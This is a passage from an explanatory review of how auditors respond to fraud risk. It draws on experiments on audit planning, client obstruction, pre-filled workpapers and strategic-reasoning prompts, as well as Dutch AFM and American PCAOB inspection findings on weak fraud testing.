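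Auditors may also disregard a warning from a good source. In an experiment by Trotman and Wright (2012), which Enget also describes, auditors received internal evidence, which managers could manipulate fairly easily, and external evidence from outside the company. When the internal evidence was mixed, the external evidence changed the auditors' ratings. When the internal evidence suggested a low risk and the external evidence a high one, the external evidence had no effect. A manager who is hiding a fraud will try to make the internal evidence look reassuring, so auditors most need the external evidence when the two conflict in this way.

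Audit partners can also respond to risk by turning down a client or raising the fee. Beaulieu (2001) gave 63 Canadian audit partners information about a prospective client, including details suggesting that its chief financial officer had either high or low integrity. Partners who judged the client to have less integrity saw more risk, and therefore recommended collecting more evidence and charging a higher fee. Collecting more evidence is again a change in extent, and Beaulieu's measure does not show whether the partners would have wanted a different kind of evidence from a client whose word they trusted less.

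A higher fee may pay for extra work, or it may compensate the firm for taking on a dangerous client. Houston, Peters and Pratt (1999), in *The audit risk model, business risk and audit-planning decisions*, separated the two with the help of a formula that auditors commonly use in planning:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts containing a material misstatement. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement arises, control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 per cent, and puts inherent risk at 80 per cent and control risk at 50 per cent. The tests may then have a detection risk of up to 12.5 per cent (0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.50)). If the controls are useless, control risk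 is 100 per cent and the limit falls to 6.25 per cent, so the auditor needs stronger tests. The formula sets a limit on detection risk but does not identify which tests would meet it.

Houston and his co-authors gave audit partners and managers one of two cases in which a material misstatement had been discovered. In one case it was an error, and in the other it was an irregularity, the older term for an intentional misstatement. The participants rated each part of the formula and the business risk, which is the danger to the audit firm itself, for example from a lawsuit. They then recommended how much to invest in the audit and what to charge.

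When an error was likely, the formula explained the planned investment better than business risk did, and the fee included no premium for risk. When an irregularity was likely, business risk explained the investment better, and the fee did include a premium. So the participants treated suspected fraud differently from error, partly as a threat to their own firm. A premium on top of the cost of the work protects the firm against losses, but it doesn't help find the fraud or protect investors who rely on the accounts.

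Cost may also influence which tests auditors choose. In *Are auditors sensitive enough to fraud?*, Makkawi and Schick (2003) surveyed 48 auditors from one of the five largest accounting firms. They described economic and industry changes that increased the risk, and asked the auditors to choose among analytical procedures and detailed tests of account balances. They explain the choices partly as a trade-off between effectiveness and efficiency. If they are right, an auditor whose plan lacks the best test may know of the test but think it too expensive.

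### How far plans on paper can be trusted

Most participants in these experiments work alone, whereas real auditors work in teams. Hammersley and her co-authors accept that a senior who plans poorly in an experiment might do better in practice by reporting the risk to a manager or partner who knows what to test. The seniors they told that fraud risk was high did see more need to consult a partner. Real auditors also reassess the risk as the audit goes on, as CAQ's *Assessing and Responding to Fraud Risk* (2024) explains, so a plan that a participant writes in one sitting may resemble a first draft of a real audit plan.

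The response could also be weaker in real audits, because a participant in an experiment can add ten tests without working late or annoying the client. *Auditor identification of fraud risk factors and their impact* found that after SAS 82 came in, auditors changed their procedures or staffing in only a minority of the real audits examined.

Enget's expert panel consisted of two audit partners, a former forensic professional and an academic. A different four people might have recommended different tests, and experts who choose tests for a known fraud have an advantage over auditors who have to discover it. Enget also describes an experiment by Boritz and colleagues (2015) in which 32 fraud specialists and 16 auditors received a version of the medical products case. The specialists chose a wider range of additional tests, but these were only marginally more effective at detecting the fraud.

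The finding that auditors change the extent of their tests more readily than the nature depends much less on an expert panel, because Hammersley and her colleagues could see from the seniors' own answers that most of the changes were larger samples. They did need the panel to claim that the plans were poor. That claim is strongest in a case like channel stuffing, where it is easy to explain why genuine delivery notes would not expose the fraud.

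Many of the experiments also lack a low-risk case. Enget criticizes the studies by Asare and Wright, Hammersley and her colleagues, and Hoffman and Zimbelman for this, since they all score auditors' plans for a company where fraud is present. A plan full of expensive tests may score well in such a study but be wasteful for the many clients that are honest. In Enget's experiment, participants who read the version without fraud were more likely to do too little testing, by the panel's standard, than those who read the version with fraud. Auditors can therefore also misjudge a safe company, which researchers cannot detect in an experiment that includes only a fraudulent one.

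Much of this research is also old, and several experiments used auditors trained before SAS 99 introduced team discussions and unpredictable tests. Newer work has not settled whether those changes were enough. Popova (2018) noted that American inspectors were still citing weak responses to the risk of misstatement as a recurring deficiency. Brazel, Carpenter and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies from 2017 to 2023 in *Recent Research on the Identification, Assessment, and Response to Fraud Risks*. According to the American Accounting Association's summary of the review, which has the same title, effective fraud detection often relies on external cues such as industry benchmarks. An auditor who compares a company's sales with those of its competitors uses evidence that the company's managers cannot easily alter.

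## Experiments on what stops auditors acting on suspicion and what helps

An auditor can suspect fraud, know of a good test for it, and still not carry it out. The client may be unpleasant to question, a colleague may have designed the test that raised the suspicion, or the file may already contain a reassuring answer from last year. The auditor may also worry that a written record of the suspicion will help someone sue the firm. Researchers have studied most of these obstacles by varying only one feature of a hypothetical audit at a time. They have tested remedies similarly, often by prompting auditors to consider how a manager would commit and hide a fraud.

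### Clients who are hard to question

Auditors depend on the client's staff for much of their evidence, and the staff can make it hard to get by answering slowly, supplying disorganised papers, limiting when they are available, or behaving aggressively. Michael Ricci and Dan Rimkus examined the effect of such behaviour in four related studies. Auditors, especially younger ones, saw uncooperative clients as riskier but scrutinised them less, according to the University of Florida's *Uncooperative clients can undermine audit quality, according to new study*.

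Time pressure could be part of the explanation. If a client takes three weeks to produce each document, every extra request makes it harder for an auditor to meet a deadline. But when Ricci and Rimkus shielded auditors from direct contact with uncooperative clients, the auditors still saw the higher risk and were no longer put off investigating it. The discomfort of dealing with these clients directly therefore seems to have been a large part of the problem.

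Dishonest managers can exploit that discomfort. In one of the experiments, experienced client managers who were deliberately misreporting were more likely to be uncooperative. They expected this to look suspicious but also to discourage the auditor from looking further, and it did both. Obstruction alone is a weak sign of fraud, since honest staff can be overworked or badly organised, but neither explanation makes the accounts more reliable.

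A firm could shield junior auditors by having a senior colleague collect the documents, but auditors sometimes learn a lot from conversation. In the lumber wholesaler case, Jones learned only by talking to the controller that the branch manager's story about relaxed credit terms was false. Ricci and Rimkus also recommend coaching junior auditors and letting them watch seniors handle difficult meetings, though these ideas need more research.

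Auditors have some reason to fear a client's reaction. In the first of two experiments in *Auditor Skepticism and Client Ill Will*, highly sceptical auditors created ill will. Clients then became more likely to recommend switching auditors and supplied less evidence. An auditor who questions a manager more sharply may therefore get less evidence. This is another reason to seek evidence from customers or a bank, whose answers depend much less on the manager's mood.

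In a survey described by McMaster University's DeGroote School of Business, nine in ten auditors said a client had behaved badly towards them. For 77 per cent, this included rude instructions about how to work or rude challenges to their audit methods, and a third reported bullying. These figures cover whole careers, so such behaviour may still be unusual in any one audit.

### Inherited tests and false alarms

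Auditors increasingly use software to compare a company's figures with other data and highlight any mismatch. An auditor who builds such a test for one client often leaves it to a successor. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment with 173 audit practitioners in which Xiaoxing Li, Anna Gold, Joseph Brazel and Justin Leiby studied what happens after this handover.

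Every participant saw the same results. The company's sales were largely consistent with its other financial data and with industry trends, but one section of the data did not fit, which raised the possibility of fraud. Some participants had developed the test, some had inherited it, and some had inherited it with a memo describing how a predecessor had developed it. Participants worked out what sales figure to expect, then decided whether the audit needed more work.

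Among those who had developed the test, 54 per cent wanted more work done and took the matter to their supervisor or the company's management, compared with 26 per cent of those who had inherited it. Li and her co-authors attribute the gap to psychological ownership, the feeling that the test is one's own. The memo raised the lower figure to 34 per cent, which closed less than a third of the gap. If the three groups were about the same size, that increase amounts to roughly five people, so the true benefit of a memo could be much larger or smaller.

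Even the 54 per cent may overstate how many auditors would have pursued the fraud effectively. Asking management to explain an odd sales figure counts as following up, but a manager who invented the sales will probably have an explanation ready.

Auditors also take less notice of software that often raises false alarms. In an experiment with practising auditors, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found little scepticism towards red flags from data tools when the rate of false positives was higher. This is partly sensible, because each alarm is then less likely to be real. If a tool raises 10 alarms and two are real frauds, each alarm has a 20 per cent chance of being real. With 100 alarms for the same two frauds, the chance falls to 2 per cent, which is below the 10 per cent needed to justify even a perfect check under the costs in the inspection game. A more selective tool may help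 such auditors more than telling them to be sceptical.

### Last year's ratings already in the form

Audit firms often copy last year's risk ratings, and the evidence for them, into this year's forms, so an auditor who changes nothing repeats last year's judgement. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*, tested how much this matters with 111 junior auditors averaging about 14 months' experience.

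The auditors read about a client and rated 19 risk factors from 1 to 5. Eight risks had risen since the previous year, six had fallen, and five had stayed the same. About half the auditors received forms that already contained last year's ratings and evidence, and the others received blank forms. Both groups could look up last year's answers in a separate file.

Some auditors in each group also received guidance from their imaginary firm. The firm told them to concentrate on whether each risk had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and not to worry about the exact number. It explained that this mattered because correctly raising a rating makes the team more likely to find misstatements, while correctly lowering one saves hours.

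| Form | Guidance | Changed risks rated in the right direction, out of 14 | Unchanged risks left alone, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled in | No | 7.39 | 4.57 |
| Blank | No | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Filled in | Yes | 9.26 | 4.48 |
| Blank | Yes | 10.11 | 3.89 |

Without guidance, auditors with filled-in forms caught about 53 per cent of the real changes in risk, while those with blank forms caught 70 per cent. But auditors with blank forms also changed 37 per cent of the ratings that should have stayed the same, compared with 9 per cent for those with filled-in forms. Blank forms made auditors more likely to change a rating whether or not the risk had changed, much as a warning can make people more likely to call any statement a lie.

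The guidance helped auditors with filled-in forms more than those with blank ones, although this difference was only marginally significant. With guidance, auditors with filled-in forms caught 66 per cent of the real changes and wrongly altered only 10 per cent of the other ratings, so they had become better at telling changed risks from unchanged ones. The evidence for this improvement was clearer.

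Bonner and Majors suggest three reasons for keeping an old rating. Auditors may think the firm approves of it, they may expect to regret a mistake less if it comes from leaving a rating alone, and changing a rating takes more effort. The filled-in forms had the worst effect on auditors who thought it acceptable to keep the old rating when unsure, and on those who cared less about accuracy. This supports the approval and effort explanations. The questions about regret produced no clear pattern, possibly because they also raised worries about cost.

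An earlier experiment by Bonner, Majors and Ritter (2018) found that reminding auditors to be sceptical and not to rely only on previous audits did not solve the problem. The later guidance was more specific and reduced auditors' work, because they no longer had to choose between, say, a 4 and a 5.

The experiment covered risks in general and measured ratings, not tests. Bonner and Majors suggest that filled-in forms could also keep auditors from considering new procedures that might detect fraud. That would fit Asare and Wright's finding that auditors made worse plans when they adapted a standard programme, but a list of tests may affect people differently from a list of ratings.

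### Compulsory advice and the risk of blame

Some auditors need help choosing a test. In the Netherlands, a standard requires auditors who find signs of fraud to consult a technical expert in their firm. The expert helps judge how likely fraud is and advises on the nature, timing and extent of further tests. Firms could decide how strictly to apply the standard. In *The Effect of Audit Standards on Fraud Consultation and Auditor Judgment*, Gold, Knechel and Wallage (2010) tested two versions of it in experiments with 208 Dutch audit managers and partners.

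The fictional client was an office furniture company whose stock records were inconsistent. The warehouse manager hinted that someone had manipulated them, while the chief financial officer blamed a new computer system. The strict rule required auditors to consult an expert and follow the advice, while the lenient rule let them decide whether to do either.

The strict rule made auditors more willing to consult. In the first experiment, they put their chance of consulting at 73 per cent on average under the strict rule and 61 per cent under the lenient rule. In the second, they put it at 82 and 58 per cent. But auditors under the strict rule also thought material fraud more likely. They put its likelihood at 66 per cent, compared with 58 per cent under the lenient rule, in the first experiment, and at 69 per cent, compared with 60 per cent, in the second. The client's situation was the same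 under both rules, so the higher estimates had no basis in the evidence.

Gold and her co-authors suspect that auditors who expected to consult an expert raised their estimates of fraud risk to justify doing so. The rule's effect on those estimates disappeared once the analysis accounted for willingness to consult. But the auditors answered both questions in the same session, so the analysis can't prove which judgement came first. A strict rule may also have drawn the auditors' attention to fraud and made the ambiguous facts look worse.

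This bias could still lead to better checks, because an expert might suggest a test that the auditor had not considered. But experts may also spend time on clients who don't need it. Only about 21 per cent of the participants had ever consulted their technical office about fraud, so a rule that gets more of them to ask could be worth some wasted consultations.

In the second experiment, auditors had either eight days or three months before reporting to a bank. With eight days left, managers rated the risk of fraud higher, but partners and senior managers rated it lower. Gold and her co-authors suggest that managers wanted a reason to bring in an expert, while partners, who answer for delays and cost overruns, were motivated to see less risk. Lowering the rating because a deadline is close is more worrying because it removes the reason for an extra check, whereas a rating that is too high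 may waste an expert's time.

Auditors may also fear that a written record of fraud risk will count against them. Eutsler, Nickell and Robb (2016) describe an experiment by Reffett (2010) in which auditors who had documented their awareness of fraud risk were more likely to face legal action once a fraud had come to light. The proposed explanation is counterfactual reasoning, in which people judge an outcome by imagining how it could have gone differently. If the file shows that the auditor knew about the risk, people can easily imagine the auditor preventing the loss.

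Eutsler and his co-authors looked for a similar pattern in the American regulator's enforcement releases on alleged frauds between 1995 and 2012. The regulator was more likely to take action against auditors whose report on the last set of fraudulent accounts had included a going concern warning, which raises doubt about whether a company can stay in business. The researchers treat the warning as evidence that the auditor knew of financial distress, an important fraud risk factor.

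This evidence is weaker than the experiment's. An auditor can warn that a company may fail without suspecting fraud, and companies close to collapse may attract more attention from regulators because investors lose more money. The releases also cover only alleged frauds, so they leave out companies where an auditor's awareness of the risk led to better tests and prevented a fraud.

*Do Professional Evaluators Give Auditors Credit for Accurate Fraud Risk Assessment?* reports an experiment on undetected fraud in which fellow professionals evaluated auditors. Accurate risk assessment had no discernible overall effect on how the professionals rated the auditors' compliance with auditing standards. It raised their opinion of the audit's quality, and a better opinion went with higher compliance ratings, but they also held accurate auditors to a higher standard.

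An auditor who records a high risk and then tests a larger sample of forged papers is in a poor position if the fraud comes out, because the file shows both the suspicion and the failure. The auditor can avoid this by choosing a better test or by recording a lower risk. These studies show how other people judge auditors after a fraud, but not whether auditors record lower risks in anticipation. Even so, the incentive to do so is a good reason to help auditors find better tests.

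### Prompts to think like the manager

Hoffman and Zimbelman tested two ways to help audit managers change a standard plan for a client with a high risk of fraud: strategic reasoning about how the client might be concealing a fraud, and brainstorming in groups. They used the fraud from Asare and Wright's medical products case, in which genuine delivery notes could support misleading sales.

A panel of fraud experts recommended changes to the standard audit plan that would work against this particular fraud. Hoffman and Zimbelman then scored auditors' plans against these recommendations, comparing auditors who had used strategic reasoning, group discussion, both or neither. Unlike in earlier experiments, auditors could not score well just by rating the risk as high or adding hours.

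Each remedy led to more effective changes than planning without it. Using both was not significantly better than using either one alone. Once managers had reasoned strategically on their own, discussion with other managers did not improve their judgements, and groups gained nothing extra from reasoning strategically together.

The two remedies may work in much the same way. A manager who imagines how the client would hide a fraud has to look beyond the standard list of tests, and so does a group whose members suggest different schemes. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest extra gain, and it had no honest client for comparison. A written prompt for one person takes less staff time than a meeting of several managers, although auditing standards require teams to hold a discussion anyway.

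Simon broke strategic thinking into smaller steps. He gave a version of the same case to auditors with an average of 32 months' experience and analysed the answers of 85 of them. Some first marked the financial results that differed from what they expected. They then listed up to three goals that could lead the managers to commit fraud, and matched each goal with the warning signs and odd results that fitted it. Finally, all the auditors listed ways management might be committing fraud and suggested tests for each.

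The prompted auditors identified more risks that matched the actual fraud but did not list more risks in total, so a larger share of their listed risks was relevant. When Simon left out five auditors with less than a year's experience, the prompted auditors still found more relevant risks, but the increase in the relevant share was no longer statistically significant. Asking auditors to write down the results they expected before seeing the real ones did not make the prompt work better.

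Auditors who found more relevant risks also proposed more tests that would target the fraud, while those who listed more irrelevant risks proposed more irrelevant tests. Simon controlled who received the prompt but not how many relevant risks each auditor found, so more skilled auditors may have done better at both tasks. The pattern still fits Simon's argument that auditors need to suspect a particular fraud before they can choose a good test for it.

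Simon also found that auditors were more likely to consult a forensic specialist when fewer of their tests were relevant, which is encouraging because those auditors had more need of help.

A prompt can also change where auditors look. In *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, auditors played a game in which they divided resources among several accounts. Without a prompt, they concentrated on the accounts that looked risky. When the researcher prompted them to think about what managers expected and how managers would respond to the audit, the auditors used more resources and put almost all of the increase into accounts that looked safe.

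Auditors with bigger budgets also did more work, but the prompt's relative effect persisted across budget levels. A manager who hides false sales in a quiet account would find this auditor harder to avoid, though good forgeries could still pass.

### How managers respond to strategic auditors

In Sealy and Simon's study, managers who knew that their auditors reasoned strategically were less likely to commit fraud, but expected to hide any fraud more carefully. Both first-order and second-order reasoning deterred fraud, according to the University of Alabama. Managers thought fraud was less risky when auditors seemed to be repeating last year's steps.

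Sealy attributes the deterrent effect to uncertainty, since managers know the auditors are planning something but not exactly what. Utah State University suggests the signal is especially useful when a new partner takes over the audit or managers have little experience of the team. Those managers have no past audits to judge by. A firm that announced a strategic approach and then repeated last year's tests would presumably lose the deterrent effect once managers noticed.

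Better concealment could cancel much of the gain. In an invented example, 10 in every 100 managers commit fraud and the audit catches 60 per cent of them, so four frauds escape. If a strategic reputation cuts the number of frauds to six but better concealment lowers the detection rate to 40 per cent, 3.6 frauds escape. Fraud has fallen by 40 per cent but undetected fraud by only 10 per cent. The real loss of detection is unknown, because Utah State's account concerns the effort managers expected to make. Auditors who advertise strategic reasoning also need tests that can detect better-hidden fraud.

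### From better ideas to different tests

Group discussion can improve auditors' ideas about fraud before they choose any tests. In Carpenter's *Audit Team Brainstorming, Fraud Risk Identification, and Fraud Risk Assessment*, teams produced fewer ideas overall than their members had produced alone, but more good ones, some of them new. After the discussion, the teams also rated the risk of fraud higher than their members had. The increase was larger when fraud was present, which suggests that discussion did more than make everyone suspicious. However, Carpenter measured only ideas and ratings, not the tests auditors would choose.

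*An Audit Partner-Led Field Intervention in Fraud Brainstorming* reports a study of real audits in which researchers gave partners guidance on leading their teams' fraud discussions. The teams became more sceptical, talked more about how management might commit fraud, and identified more fraud risks, including new ones. A larger share of their responses to risks changed the nature of tests rather than their extent or timing. But the teams did not plan more tests overall, or more tests that were new or unpredictable.

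These results are compatible, because a team can change the mix of its responses without increasing their number. For example, instead of enlarging six samples and changing the nature of four tests, a team might enlarge four samples and change the nature of six tests. The changed tests could use methods the team already knew, such as writing to customers. That might be an improvement, but a manager who has seen those methods before could prepare for them. The researchers measured the teams' plans and discussions, so the results do not establish that the teams found more fraud.

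Changing the forms that auditors fill in may be easier than changing how partners lead meetings. As the previous section described, auditors in Popova's experiment added more new tests for a high-risk client when they rated the risk of error and the risk of fraud separately. The wording of a form can also matter. Bedard and Graham asked auditors about their actual clients, giving some auditors a form that emphasised risks and their consequences. These auditors identified more risk factors than those given a less negative form, but only for their higher-risk clients. Auditors' decisions to test particular figures were more closely related to specific risk factors than to overall ratings, so a form that draws out those factors might help auditors direct their work better.

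Training is a less certain remedy, because learning to recognise fraud may not teach auditors to plan for it. Enget found this pattern among participants with fraud qualifications. In her experiment, the benefit of scepticism also seemed to depend on fraud qualifications and informal training when auditors rated risk, but on formal fraud training when they planned. More senior auditors were more likely to do too much testing, so assigning the work to someone more senior may not produce a better-targeted plan either.

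Popova's separate ratings and the guidance to partners produced the clearest changes in the nature of tests. In Hoffman and Zimbelman's experiment, strategic reasoning and group discussion made plans more effective against a known fraud. Simon's prompt improved auditors' ideas about the fraud but was linked to better tests only indirectly. The prompt in the audit game moved work to neglected accounts. The Dutch duty to consult and Carpenter's team discussions raised auditors' estimates of the risk, but neither experiment examined whether the auditors chose a different kind of test.

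## Evidence from audit files and regulators' inspections

Audit files show how auditors respond to fraud risk in real audits, where extra tests take time and may strain relations with the client. Auditors must record the risks they identify and the tests they perform, so a researcher or an inspector can compare the two. The files seldom show which clients were committing fraud, so they are better evidence of whether auditors changed their checks than of whether the changes worked.

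### How often auditors changed their plans

The study of real audits after SAS 82, mentioned earlier, covered 202 clients of three large audit firms. Auditors changed their procedures or staffing in 20 per cent of the first year's audits and 31 per cent of the second year's. The researchers counted changes to the nature, timing or extent of tests, tests that auditors added or dropped, and the use of more experienced staff.

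The researchers concluded that auditors were adjusting their work to the risk of fraud, because decisions about the extent of testing, the staff and the list of tests were related to the number and type of fraud risk factors in the file and to the client's overall risk. They mentioned no such link for the nature or timing of tests in their summary, although a test added to the list may well be of a new kind.

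Clients differed in how many risk factors they had, and the standard programme may be adequate for a client with few, so an unchanged plan was not necessarily a failure. The rise in the second year could mean that auditors were learning to respond to fraud risk, or just that they were recording their responses more carefully, as SAS 82 required. Auditors who had already decided to do more work may also have listed more risk factors to justify it.

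A good team discussion may make auditors more likely to adjust their testing to the risk of fraud. Brazel, Carpenter and Jenkins (2010), in *Auditors' Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud*, surveyed auditors about the fraud discussions in 179 real audits and developed a measure of their quality, which varied considerably. When the quality was high, the amount of fraud-related testing was more closely related to the team's rating of fraud risk. A team that had a poor discussion might rate the risk as high and still test much as it would for a low-risk client.

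The survey relied on auditors' own accounts, and a team that did a lot of fraud testing may remember its discussion as a good one. Conscientious teams may also hold better discussions and do better testing, even if the discussions don't improve the testing.

### A Dutch review of audits with known fraud risks

The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), which supervises audit firms, reviewed 32 audits at 13 firms for *Insufficient audit procedures in response to fraud risks* (2025). The audits covered accounts for the 2022 and 2023 financial years. The AFM reviewed four audits from each of the three firms licensed to audit public-interest entities, such as listed companies and banks, and two from each of the other ten, which it calls regular firms.

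AFM deliberately picked audits in which the auditor's published opinion described a variety of fraud risks. The auditors had therefore noticed these risks and judged them serious, so the review concentrated on whether they carried out suitable tests. In each audit, AFM examined the tests for management override and for at least one risk specific to the client.

In 23 of the 32 audits, the AFM found that the auditor lacked sufficient and appropriate evidence on at least one fraud risk. It also counted several more specific problems, and many audits had more than one.

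| Problem AFM found | Audits, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence on at least one fraud risk | 23 |
| Weak tests for management override | 15 |
| No suitable element of unpredictability | 13 |
| Weak tests of journal entries | 11 |
| Inaccurate description of the fraud work in the published opinion | 10 |
| Insufficient professional scepticism | 6 |

The regular firms fell short in 17 of 20 audits, and the firms with a public-interest licence in 6 of 12. If both kinds of firm were equally likely to fall short and the audits were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time. But audits at the same firm share training and templates, and AFM notes that results differed among the three licensed firms, so one good or bad firm could account for much of the gap. Only half of the 12 audits at the licensed firms were of public-interest entities,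 so the figures compare types of firm rather than types of client.

#### Corruption

A company that wants a foreign contract may pay a local agent a commission, and the agent may pass some of it on as a bribe. In one audit with a corruption risk, the auditor obtained a list of agents' invoices but did not review the agents' contracts or identify what the company had received in return. This check would not detect a real invoice for work that never took place.

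Another auditor responded to the fraud risk by analysing payments to countries with high perceived levels of corruption and selecting some for further checking. But the auditor did not test several of these payments properly, failing to confirm their business purpose from source documents.

Auditors also tended to treat payments to agents as too small to matter, without considering the much larger sales the agents had helped to win. *Auditors' Response to Client Corruption* (Brown, Joe and colleagues, 2025) describes how costly small payments can become. Walmart illegally paid a Brazilian intermediary $527,000 and made payments of about $27 million in Mexico. It later paid American regulators $282 million in settlements and spent another $900 million on investigations.

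In some files, the AFM found that auditors had not adequately followed up conspicuous entries, including some with the word "kick-back" in the description. One auditor did much better, listing everyone to whom the client had made only one payment and, although the total was small, investigating recipients whose names or countries looked suspicious. The auditor then asked questions about them and obtained source documents.

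#### Revenue and payments to suppliers

For revenue, some auditors carried out only the standard tests they would apply to any large item, whatever its risk. Others did not specifically test the assertion at risk. An assertion is a claim implied by a figure in the accounts, such as that the sales took place or that they belong to the right year. If managers may have moved January's sales into December, the auditor has to check the dates, because proof that the sales took place won't expose the problem.

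Some auditors did not perform planned tests of payments. Others looked only at the largest suppliers or a single bank account, or did not establish that a supplier existed and had delivered what it had invoiced. If the supplier is fictitious, matching its invoice to the payment only confirms that the money left the company.

In many of the audits, auditors relied on what the client's staff told them and did not compare it with source documents. That comparison is only a modest check, because a forged invoice would pass it.

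In audits of company groups, some lead auditors failed to follow up on oddities that a subsidiary's auditors had reported to them. This kind of failure would be hard to observe in an experiment with auditors working alone.

#### Journal entries and unpredictable tests

The AFM found that auditors often treated management override as a standard risk and designed few tests for the particular client. Most auditors selected journal entries only by size, which a manager can evade by keeping entries small, as happened at HealthSouth. A few auditors also looked for suspicious words, entries made outside working hours, or entries by people who rarely made them.

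Some auditors accepted a selected entry because its description sounded reasonable. Others referred to a test in another part of the audit file, but that part contained no evidence that anyone had tested the entry.

In some of the 13 audits without suitable unpredictability, the auditor had tried to include a surprise. One auditor counted stock at certain sites but announced the sites in advance. Others relied on the same sampling as every year, which management would expect. By contrast, one auditor visited large and small building projects without notice to compare their actual and reported progress. AFM found few examples of auditors changing the timing of a test to address a fraud risk.

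The AFM found that auditors had often failed to adapt the nature and extent of their tests. Its press release, *Auditors need to adopt a more specific and in-depth approach* (2025), calls for more specific and more extensive tests. In the experiments, by contrast, auditors readily enlarged their samples, perhaps because no one had to test the extra items.

### Better recognition of fraud risk

In *Towards improved fraud risk analysis* (November 2025), AFM assessed the analysis of fraud risk in 12 audits by six firms licensed to audit public-interest entities. It found far fewer problems than in a similar review in 2023. The auditors identified obvious risk factors in almost all cases, usually explained why each did or did not amount to a fraud risk, and described the risks more specifically.

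The firms had introduced training, coaching during audits and easier access to fraud experts. One method was an escape room, in which auditors dealt with realistic situations from a fraudster's point of view. But the firms had little evidence of which measures worked, and some auditors did not know about the new procedures or did not follow them.

Auditors also still dismissed the presumed risk of fraud in revenue too readily. AFM cites the Dutch accountants' institute's analysis of audit opinions on 2023 accounts, in which auditors identified this risk in 79 per cent of all opinions but only 54 per cent of those for public-interest entities. One firm reduced dismissals by tracking which auditors made them most often and discussing the cases with them.

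The November review covered how auditors recognise and assess fraud risk, so it doesn't show that they now carry out better tests. The auditors in the earlier review had also identified fraud risks, but most still collected too little evidence. AFM announced that it would separately review fraud-related tests at licensed firms in 2026. Its risk map for the profession, *Risicokaart accountancy en verslaggeving*, lists the danger that auditors do too little about fraud risks they have identified, although this is a concern and not a new measurement.

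### American inspections since 2007

American inspectors have made similar complaints for almost two decades. In January 2007, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, published a report on auditors' responsibilities for fraud (PCAOB, 2007). The report is based on important or recurring observations from the board's inspections and does not identify the firms.

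*PCAOB Report* (McIntyre, 2007) quotes several inspection findings, including that auditors often documented their consideration of fraud "merely by checking off items on standard audit programs and checklists". Some teams discussed fraud only after they had planned the audit and begun substantial testing, so any new idea would have meant reworking the plan. Inspectors also found auditors who had identified fraud risk factors but did not respond appropriately. According to CFO, a PCAOB report criticised auditors who performed the required tests "mechanically" and did not change the plan when the risk seemed more serious.

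The 2007 report did not include the number of audits with each problem. The D&O Diary's *PCAOB Says Auditors Should Sharpen Fraud Detection* (2007) objects that readers can't judge how serious the problems were, or whether any auditors had missed a real fraud. McIntyre's article also cautions against reading the findings as an indictment of the whole system, because inspectors collected them from many audits. The report shows that these failures recurred, but it can't be used to estimate how common they were.

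American criticism of audit testing continued in 2015, when the PCAOB faulted auditors for failing to carry out tests that specifically addressed fraud risks and other significant risks, according to The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Calls on Auditors to be More Cognizant of Risk*.

In October 2022, the staff of the SEC's chief accountant wrote in *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* that inspectors were still finding auditors who responded to fraud risks only by asking questions, or who did too little testing of journal entries. They warned auditors not to "default to merely increasing sample sizes". They also considered the risk description "fraudulent revenue recognition" too broad to help an auditor design a good test, which fits Simon's argument that auditors need to suspect a particular fraud first.

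PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives examples of auditors who received evidence that contradicted their original risk assessment and did not revise it. In some other audits, the team analysed revenue with software and found data unrelated to revenue, but did not consider what this meant for the test. Such oddities often have innocent explanations, and the report covers audit quality in general, so the examples may concern honest errors as much as fraud.

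### What a deficiency rate measures

In 2024, PCAOB inspectors reviewed parts of more than 800 audits at 171 firms. They expected 39 per cent of these audits to have at least one Part I.A deficiency, down from 46 per cent in 2023. Part I.A of a PCAOB report lists the most serious deficiencies, where inspectors believe the firm issued its opinion without enough evidence.

Inspectors choose some audits at random and others because they look risky, and then usually concentrate on the hardest parts. The PCAOB staff update gives separate results for the two groups.

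| Selection | Any deficiency, 2023 | Any deficiency, 2024 | Part I.A deficiency, 2023 | Part I.A deficiency, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67% | 76% | 39% | 19% |
| Based on risk | 67% | 74% | 40% | 37% |

Serious deficiencies in 2024 were about twice as common in the audits that inspectors chose for their risk as in the others. In 2023 the rates in the two groups were nearly the same, so no fixed correction can convert a published rate into a rate for all audits. The AFM's figure of 23 in 32 is also hard to generalize, because the AFM picked audits with a variety of recorded fraud risks. Auditors who record such risks may be more careful than those who miss them, or may have harder clients.

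A deficiency in an audit also doesn't mean that the auditor missed a fraud. An auditor who never checks whether a supplier exists has done poor work even if the supplier is genuine, and an audit that meets every standard can still miss a fraud because several people colluded to hide it. If 3 per cent of companies had a material fraud, AFM's sample of 32 would contain about one, which is too few to measure how often auditors detect fraud, even if AFM had known which company it was.

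Inspectors judge the work mainly from documents, which can make an audit look worse or better than it was. According to CFO's *PCAOB Finds Audit Deficiencies at PwC* (2006), the PCAOB may treat a test as not performed when the file contains no record of it and there is no other persuasive evidence, even if the firm claims to have done it. An audit could therefore count as deficient because a partner questioned a manager closely but wrote down very little.

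Errors that overstate the auditors' work are more worrying. In some of the ten Dutch audits with inaccurate published descriptions, the auditors reported fraud tests that they had not performed, or had performed only in part. Auditors can also improve a file after the audit, because American firms have had up to 45 days after releasing their report to complete it. The PCAOB is shortening this period to 14 days, partly to reduce the opportunity for improper changes. Its inspectors have the same problem as auditors, because the people they review prepare much of the evidence.

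The inspectors' own standards may change too. Serious deficiencies at the four largest American firms fell from 26 per cent of inspected audits in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) argues that better auditing is unlikely to explain all of the 2025 fall. If the recent trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent, and with about 64 audits sampled at each firm, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

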